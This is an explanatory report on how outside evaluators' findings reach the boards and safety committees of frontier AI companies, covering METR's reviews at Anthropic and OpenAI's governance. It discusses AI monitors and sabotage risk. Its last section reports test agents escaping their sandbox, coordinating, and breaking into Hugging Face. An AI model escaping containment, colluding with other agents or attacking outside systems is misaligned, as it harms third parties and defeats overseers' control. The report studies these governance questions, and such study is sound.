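# How External Evaluators' Findings Reach the Boards and Risk Committees of Frontier AI Companies

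## Who tests frontier AI companies, and where a finding can go

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They let external evaluators test those models, usually before release. These evaluators are non-profit research groups, commercial firms and government institutes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let outsiders examine the companies themselves, including their internal systems and staff. A finding is an evaluator's conclusion that something is wrong, uncertain or riskier than the company says. It changes little until it reaches someone who can act on it. An engineer can repair a fault, a chief executive can postpone a launch, and a board of directors can replace the chief executive.

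In July and August 2026 two non-profit evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They found several new vulnerabilities in it. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by the Reuters reporters Soni and Mehraj, reports that OpenAI received a full internal report of 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary in October, some ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

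Soni and Mehraj do not name the people at OpenAI who read the 61 pages. The evaluation team, which runs the company's own tests, would be an obvious first reader. It could pass the report to the head of safety, who could pass it to the chief executive. Internal audit, if the company has such a department, might read it as evidence about the company's controls. A committee of directors might ask for it before a launch. Outside the company, a regulator might want the full text, while everybody else has the summary. At any of these steps, somebody can shorten the report, add a reassuring cover note or decide not to pass it on.

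### Boards, committees and internal audit

A board of directors oversees a company but delegates running it to managers. It sets how much risk the company may take and answers to shareholders and others for the result. The chief executive may be a director, and may chair the board, so a report "to the board" can go to the person whose decisions it criticises. One way to avoid this is to use an independent committee, made up of directors who are not managers of the company. The board gives the committee one area to oversee, such as audit, risk or safety.

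Internal audit is a department of the company that checks the company's controls. Unlike other departments, it reports to the board and not to the managers it checks. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, this requires the board to hire and dismiss the head of internal audit, approve the department's plan and resources, and give the head free access to directors, including private sessions with no managers present.

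The IIA arranges all these roles in its three lines model, which many industries use to divide up risk work. The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and manage the risks of doing so. At an AI company, these are the researchers and engineers who train and release models. The second line is the specialists who advise the first line on risk, monitor that risk and challenge how the first line handles it. It would include compliance, information security and probably most of an AI company's safety staff. Internal audit is the third line, and the board sits above all three. The IIA's diagram of the model puts outsiders ("external assurance providers") beside the whole structure. Their job is to meet legal and regulatory expectations, and to add to the company's own checks when management or the board asks.

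According to the IIA's text, second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting line. So if a finding at an AI company reaches only the safety team, it has stayed with management, however conscientious the team is.

Internal audit can help a finding get past that point. The IIA's professional standards, quoted in its *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), require the head of internal audit to coordinate with outside providers of assurance and to consider relying on their work. So in a company with a working audit department, the head of internal audit, whose main duty is to the board, has a reason to ask for the outside evaluator's report. The IIA reissued the three lines model on 8 July 2026 with boards as its primary audience, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, notes that the new text puts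 more weight on coordination with outsiders. But in a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, cited in *The Case for Integrated Assurance*, 60% said that their organisation had not started to integrate its assurance work or was at an early stage, and 9% called their effort mature.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) was an early attempt to apply the three lines model to AI companies. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) then argued for the third line, internal audit, which could identify risk practices that do not work and give directors a more accurate picture of the current level of risk. He conceded that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on people who can recognise bad practices. That last condition is hard to meet at AI companies, since few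 people are competent to judge a monitoring system for AI agents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (December 2025) covers practical design, and presents internal audit as attractive because it applies to the whole company, while a model test applies to one model.

### Kinds of outsider

Most outside testing of frontier AI has examined a single model. The company gives a contracted tester access through an API, which lets the tester's software send requests to the model and read its replies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such a tester can learn little about the company's own systems and habits. The tester also may not control whether the results are published. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic sorted its outside evaluators into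 three tiers in October 2026, and those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

Other outsiders review what the company has written about itself. They may read a risk report, in which the company argues that a model is safe enough to use or release, and assess whether the evidence supports the argument. Or they may check whether the company has kept its promises. For example, the Anthropic safety policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) required the company to commission a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it had met the policy's main procedural commitments. These reviewers see the reasoning behind a decision, which model testers seldom do, but they depend on what the company has written down.

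Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which evaluators have employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, typically in the company's own offices. In METR and Redwood's small pilot at OpenAI, both researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices. Anthropic has gone further, giving six METR employees office space, hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Embedded evaluators can come across information that nobody thought to send them. They can also have commercial ties to the company they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this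 alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties.

An external auditor checks a company's claims or controls against a stated standard and gives a formal opinion. The profession hardly exists yet for AI safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. It defines four levels of confidence that an audit can give. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, at which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Demand for audits may arrive before the methods are ready, because six companies committed to using external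 auditors in an accord signed at the White House in September 2026.

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models, using public money and sometimes knowledge that private testers are not allowed to hold. The government has their findings from the start. But these institutes are not necessarily regulators and may have no power to order a company to do anything.

One organisation can have more than one of these roles. METR has tested models through an API and has also worked inside two companies, so readers cannot tell from an evaluator's name alone which route its finding took.

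### What companies say outside assessments are for

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, published *Third-Party Assessments* on 4 August 2025. It gives the companies' common account of why they invite outsiders in, and describes practices that members use or are considering. Members' internal teams typically assess risk in two stages. They first ask whether a model has a dangerous capability, for example whether it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it does, they ask whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Outsiders can help at either stage, and the Forum gives three purposes for their help.

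Confirmation means checking the company's own work. An assessor may rerun a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold, review whether a quiz on laboratory protocols measures the step that would hold a weapon-maker back, or trace the company's whole argument from evidence to the claim of safety. Robustness testing checks whether the company's conclusion holds when assessors use their own methods or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. Supplementation adds capacity, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test that the company lacks the expertise to design.

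The Forum says very little about who should receive the results. It writes that outside assessments can complement but not replace internal safety processes and corporate governance, and it wants recommendations that inform the developer's decisions, but it names no board, committee or internal audit department as a recipient. Its closing list of future work includes protocols for sharing findings, with a reminder to protect proprietary information. This is partly a matter of scope, because the Forum set aside auditing and regulatory compliance and did not claim to be writing standards. But in the process it describes, assessors trade feedback with the developer's teams. That suits supplementation, where the specialist is there to help the team, but it is more awkward for confirmation, where the people whose work is under review are likely to hear the verdict first.

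### Why the recipient matters

The managers who receive a finding often also decide when the model launches. Under the Anthropic policy quoted in the 2025 rating of safety frameworks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether to deploy a model. If they chose to deploy, they shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, "before moving forward". The board also approved the policy and received the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards. The raters gave Anthropic 25% on whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk, because it had no designated risk committee.

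Management filtering occurs when managers omit, soften, delay or merge a finding before directors see it. It played a part at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell and at Boeing. A manager acting in good faith may summarise 61 pages as one line under "resolved" because they believe the fix is nearly done. Outsiders can rarely detect this filtering. Brundage and colleagues complain that public information seldom shows even whether a company has softened or withheld a negative result.

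There is still a good case for telling managers first. Only they can patch a monitoring system, they know it best, and they may be right that the evaluator has misread something. Few directors could judge a raw technical report, and a board that received every one would soon stop reading them. Charnock and colleagues accept this and propose that a named senior employee responsible for safety answer for the company's response, while serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a comparable oversight body. That leaves open who decides that a concern is serious. If the senior employee decides, management still filters what reaches the board.

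### Six questions

The arrangements for AI evaluators differ a good deal from one another, and even more from those for bank examiners or financial auditors. They can be compared by asking the same six questions about each.

1. Who receives the finding first? The first reader usually frames it for everybody after. For the OpenAI pilot, the public answer is "OpenAI" and nothing more exact.

2. Who can edit or withhold it? Many contracts give the company a redaction right, the power to remove specified information from the evaluator's report. Its effect depends on the details. METR may publish on Anthropic without approval and, where Anthropic removes something, may explain the nature of the removal and whether it thinks it justified; METR and Redwood had no such freedom over the OpenAI summary. Redaction for the public also need not mean redaction for directors. Brundage and colleagues would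 give boards and executives the full text.

3. Does the evaluator meet directors without managers in the room? The private session is routine for internal auditors under the IIA's model. It lets a director ask what the written report left out, and whether anybody leaned on its author.

4. How soon do directors learn? Before a launch they can still stop it. Afterwards they can only ask for repairs or a withdrawal, and by then customers may depend on the product.

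5. Who checks the remediation? Remediation means fixing what the finding identified and checking that the fix works. A company that reports its own patches as complete has done only the first half in public view.

6. Where can the evaluator go if the board does nothing? Charnock and colleagues list four possible arrangements for escalation: no formal procedure, a senior safety employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government body. They would bring in government for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that the other mechanisms have failed to address. An evaluator who may publish without permission has a further resort. One who needs the company's consent to publish, and has no agreed route to a regulator, may have nowhere to go at all.

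## Anthropic: METR's reviews and its team inside the company

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to say it had "audited" Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-4. It had done this early work under a non-disclosure agreement and was neither allowed nor required to tell outsiders what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would inform a decision to release a model. By October 2026, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and could publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

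### Reviewing the company's own case

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible, and gave METR drafts to criticise. METR's job was to test the company's argument, which is a smaller task than working out the risk from scratch.

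METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives a fairly full account of what Anthropic shared. Anthropic gave METR the complete report, the redacted version it meant to publish, sample data from earlier tests of the models, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its danger thresholds. It also shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, so METR could read what the internal reviewers thought before anyone had cut their text for publication.

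Early on, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which the company's argument seemed to depend and asked it to confirm them. It then asked for more detail, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. That question was meant to detect management filtering, but Anthropic itself supplied the answer. The company replied partly in writing and partly in calls with staff. METR could not publish the replies to the checklist.

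Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the planned redactions. METR reviewed their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any removed material was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic trains its models and filters the training data, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR accepted the company's two reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets.

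METR's agreement with the report depended partly on redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this evidence for the public. The final report disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, but did not give the estimate itself.

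METR's review also went through drafts. An earlier version listed 23 issues, six of which METR considered significant. The published version lists twelve, some of them new, and three of them significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the dropped issues in its own report, which is much of the point of showing a company a draft. But a director who read only the published review would learn the earlier total from a footnote, and would not learn what at least twelve of those issues were. How much that matters depends on the issues, but a board might reasonably want to know that its managers' earlier draft had six significant problems, even if the final one had three.

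METR agreed overall that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident in some of its inferences from the model's visible reasoning. It recommended better incident tracking and further tests.

METR reviewed more of Anthropic's documents in 2026. Its list of publications includes a review, dated 12 March, of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR also reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the section relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs that the company's work was speeding up, and a survey of how staff used the models. Anthropic summarised the results.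 METR had seen some of this evidence during other joint work, but it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out.

A summary of internal evidence is harder for a reader to deal with than the redactions of 2025, because it has no marked cuts to show a director where to ask for more.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR made its own assessment of whether the AI agents these companies use internally could start running without people's knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly do this on a small scale, but could not make themselves very hard to stop.

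Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored them, and how fast its research was moving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. One week before publication, METR sent the four companies a draft, told them it was not asking for their approval, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

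None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had submitted certain reports for approval. But it also wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it was frank about the compromises:

- A company could leave without any public notice at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information.
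- Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction explicitly only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and this affected both the design of the pilot and its smaller decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

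METR still stood by its conclusions, and most of these choices are easy to defend. Companies took part voluntarily, and the pilot would have produced nothing if all four had left. But the choices create a problem for directors. If METR holds something back, even a board that reads everything METR wrote will miss it. A director would have to ask METR in a private session what it had decided not to write down.

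The private reports would probably be more useful to a board than the public one, since each dealt with a single company. METR says only that they went to the participants. The exercise covered a period of time rather than a model release, and METR intends to repeat it. A report on this schedule may arrive when no launch is pending, so it would suit a regular item on a board's agenda better than a decision about a particular model.

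METR also drew on a separate exercise in which one of its staff had spent three weeks examining some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. An Anthropic staff member had started that collaboration. Findings from such an arrangement will tend to go to the staff who set it up, who can also fix the problems.

### The dispute over publication

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies bring outside evaluators into their workplaces. He said that month that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-offering document, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan for pacing AI development that Anthropic will carry out without the rest of the industry.

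Despite the promise, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters this, in a story The Indian Express carried as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One of the people said the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

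The sources were anonymous, and Anthropic objected in part to their description, saying that "significant control" did not accurately characterise *all* of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got used to each other. One person familiar with the talks said that by 8 October Anthropic had softened its position towards some evaluators.

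On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR and a three-tier system that makes the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar evaluators a rule. The table is based on the Reuters report carried by NDTV.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic may require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute publicly | None |
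| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to soften its criticism, even if Anthropic doesn't intend it. Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, the AI business owned by Accenture, to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. It had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

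METR's position is much stronger, because it has six employees working inside the company. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on the risks of misaligned AI. METR's employees can hear an engineer's doubts directly, before a manager summarizes them in a risk report. They can also check a month later whether a problem has been fixed, which reviewers of a finished document seldom can.

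Press reports differ on whether the narrow categories of redaction limit what a report includes or what METR can see. According to CNA and UA.News, Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture from a report. According to NDTV, this material is off limits to METR altogether. METR can tell the public that something relevant is missing if it has read, for example, a privileged memo about an incident, but it may not know that there is anything to object to if it never sees the memo. METR has said that its report will describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access, which would help in either case.

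### From METR to the board

The October terms govern what METR may tell the public. Anthropic's internal rules determine what its directors see. The main one is the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy for assessing catastrophic risks and linking the results to decisions about developing and releasing models.

Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom* describes version 3.0 of the policy secondhand. According to this account, feedback from the review of a risk report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who give final approval. Anthropic then shares the approved report and the underlying feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the description is right, directors should get more than management's conclusion, since "underlying feedback" would most naturally include an outside review. It is unclear whether they get METR's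 full text or a summary. Either way, the chief executive and the officer, whose decision the review may criticise, read it first.

The rule as described applies to risk reports. METR's team inside the company may also write about incidents and everyday practices, and a finding about how engineers handle alarms at night, for example, is not feedback on a risk report. Unless another rule covers such findings, managers would decide whether directors heard of them before the public did.

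The Trust is a less familiar recipient. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who can select and remove some of Anthropic's directors and, in time, a majority of them. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees do not run the company or sit in its management meetings. According to *The Filing* (2026), a blog post, the Trust can request outside reviews of risk reports, approve the choice of reviewers and receive regular safety briefings.

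This could be the best route Anthropic has for an outside finding, because a body that requests a review and approves the reviewer is well placed to ask for the full result. A briefing from the company is much weaker, since managers prepare it. But the agreement that governs the Trust is not public (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so outsiders cannot check whether the trustees can demand METR's unredacted text or speak privately with its staff.

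The board also has a committee that could naturally receive METR's findings. Anthropic filed its registration statement for a share offering (an S-1) on 26 October 2026. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report on the filing, the board has a safety and risk committee with two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither manages Anthropic, and loops lists both among the directors whom the Trust elected. The committee is an improvement on 2025, when Anthropic had none.

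No published account of METR's arrangement describes a route from METR to that committee or to any other director. The reports by NDTV, CNA and UA.News mention no private session with board members, no copy of METR's findings for the committee or the Trust, and no procedure for raising an urgent concern without going through management. METR's contract may include such rights, but if so, it is odd that nobody has mentioned them, because they would answer one of the more obvious criticisms of the deal.

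### What the directors could do with it

A finding that reached the board would go to a body with an unusual distribution of power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust elects and removes a majority of the authorised board. After the offering, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board, and her brother, the chief executive, is a member.

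NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It can only change the directors, who could then dismiss him. In early October 2026, the board had seven seats, of which four were the Trust's to fill, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors from the Trust's side and three others, two of them the Amodei siblings. Under the company's certificate at the time, loops writes, the chief executive broke ties. If the directors had split evenly over a finding about his own decision, the rule would on its face have let him settle the matter.

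According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust will elect three directors directly after the offering, and the other shareholders will elect three. The Trust will nominate the seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but the appointment needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. For reasons like these, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that the Trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety beyond a certain point. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

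The directors could still use a finding if it reached them. The two on the safety committee could ask managers difficult questions, delay their support for a launch, or take the matter to the trustees who elected them.

### Is publication enough?

Critics of the arrangement doubt that METR has the staff, independence or authority to be much of a check. Anthropic compared embedded evaluators with the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that this comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He expects them to have as much to read as an employee does, and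 to spend most of their time keeping up while also trying to design their own tests.

Krell was speaking from his experience of security audits, and he said he would rather have the six than not. Others quoted alongside him were warmer. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security thought outsiders are more likely to notice what a company overlooked if they can see how it reached its answers than if they only check the answers. Fredde is probably right that this kind of access is better. Krell is probably also right that there is too little of it, which Anthropic could address by letting METR send more people.

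Independence is harder to achieve. Anthropic chooses its evaluators and controls the access they rely on. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access comes at a cost. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report shows that the relationship still affects its judgement, at least in small things.

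Bank examiners work for regulators with legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic's own policy does not make up for this difference, because Version 3 dropped the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected to this change and Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Without an automatic stop, someone has to be persuaded to act on a serious finding, so it matters a great deal who reads it.

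A good reply to much of this is that METR can publish without a veto, and directors can read what it publishes. Anthropic's managers cannot shorten a public report or replace it with a reassuring summary, and a director who ignores it does so in view of shareholders and the press. METR's right to dispute redactions also helps. When METR announces that it disagrees with a cut, directors learn that there is a passage worth reading, and unlike the public, they are in a position to ask for it.

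Publication works well for a finding that is finished, well supported and not urgent. It works much less well before a launch, because a public report takes time to write and clear, and a company can release a model during a wait like the one for the OpenAI summary. It is also a poor way to raise tentative concerns, such as that a team has become reluctant to report problems or that a safety argument depends on one tired person's judgement. METR has said that it leaves out some unflattering claims that it cannot solidly defend. A director could still benefit from hearing them privately, and could then make inquiries that METR cannot.

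METR also has few options if it reports a problem and Anthropic does not fix it. The October reports mention no requirement that Anthropic reply to a finding and no regulator METR could take it to. METR could publish again and say the problem is unresolved. It could then withdraw its team, which the public would notice, but it would lose the access that let it find the problem.

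## OpenAI: the board's safety committee and what reaches it

The safety committee of OpenAI's board can block a model's release. It learns about models mainly from the managers who want to release them, and OpenAI's directors have clashed with management before over relying on it for information.

### The 2023 dispute

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

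Helen Toner, one of the three, gave her account on *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024. She said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

The journalist Keach Hagey describes two episodes in her 2025 book about Altman, *The Optimist*. In the first, Altman told directors that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. In the second, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and the directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a board meeting.

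OpenAI rejected Toner's criticism. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed Altman's dismissal and concluded that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

Taylor's reply does not fully answer Toner's complaint, because the review examined why the directors had dismissed Altman, while Toner was describing what they had been able to find out. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive over inaccurate reports without believing that any product is dangerous. If Hagey's account of the India test is right, OpenAI had a formal safety process, but its directors learned of a breach by chance.

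### The committee and its powers

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and at first managers helped run it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*, Altman led it with fellow directors Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Carrier Management (2024) adds that its members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of security, Matt Knight. The committee's first job was a 90-day review of the company's safety practices, which managers like these had largely developed.

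After the review, OpenAI made the committee an independent body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, and the committee, with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

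The committee's power grew firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, had long controlled the business, so the company needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change. The terms they agreed included these:

- The committee stays with the Foundation. It can require safeguards, and can go as far as halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
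- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but may attend its board meetings and see what its directors receive about safety.
- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

This gives the committee more direct power over a launch than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can only choose directors. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had met certain conditions. He declined to say whether it had ever done so.

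The other members at that time were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency. All three were also directors of the business, which gives them a better view of the company than an outsider would have but also makes them partly responsible for its commercial results. Kolter is more detached. He has a useful right to see what the business's directors see, but managers decide most of what those directors are sent, and the terms do not entitle him to an evaluator's report that managers have not shared with the directors.

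### How an outside result moves through the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For each, OpenAI defines a High threshold, above which a model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, above which it needs them during development as well. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, oversees the process. Under version 2, dated April 2025, it works like this:

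1. OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a model and send the results to the advisory group in a Capabilities Report.
2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include tests by outside evaluators.
3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the planned protections and the risk that would remain. OpenAI may invite outsiders to attack the safeguards, and the group may ask an independent expert for an opinion on the evidence.
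4. The group recommends deployment, more testing or better safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
5. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can review them and require reports from leadership, and the board can reverse them.

Outside results therefore usually enter the process because someone at OpenAI asked for them. The company commits to outside testing only if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. Any expert opinion given to the advisory group becomes part of its evidence, but the group does not have to seek one.

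Evaluators' findings reach the committee last. It can request almost anything, but a director has to know that an awkward report exists before asking for it. The framework does not require anyone to send the committee an evaluator's text, sets no deadline for doing so before a launch, and does not provide for the evaluator and the committee to meet. OpenAI's 2024 promise to brief the committee on major releases helps with the timing, but the leaders who give the briefings also decide on the releases.

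Two provisions in the framework could help a determined director. First, OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, the group's decision and its reasoning. If an outside expert disagreed with the group, the committee could find the disagreement in that record. Second, employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can raise concerns about breaches of the policy. The framework gives outside evaluators neither right. An evaluator that thought the group had misread its results would have to rely on its contract or a sympathetic employee.

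The usual argument for telling managers first also applies here. It justifies having experts read a finding first, but not withholding a copy from the committee.

OpenAI commits more clearly to reporting rule changes to the board's safety committee than to reporting findings. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits it to presenting material updates of the framework to the committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. When a safety incident occurs, staff judge its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". As in the older policy, outside experts may help the advisory group.

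### The rewrite

Some of these steps may already be out of date. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It had just concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test those capabilities before deployment. These tests would come after the company's own preliminary assessment.

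It is also unclear who now handles the first step. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) records in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the team has been split up, outside evaluators may have lost their usual contact, and it may have become harder to trace who is responsible for passing on a result.

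On 18 November 2026, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a process with more checkpoints, in which a model must pass a safety review before employees use it and another before release. The first review could let directors intervene earlier, which matters because a model that employees use for practical work can do damage long before any customer sees it. But OpenAI writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which does not guarantee that any particular decision will reach a director. This wording comes from a blog post, and the new framework itself may be stricter.

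### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent tries to break into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. They got out through Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

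Several people at OpenAI saw warning signs first. The table follows the account that OpenAI gives in its technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The report describes no halt to the work |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
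| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
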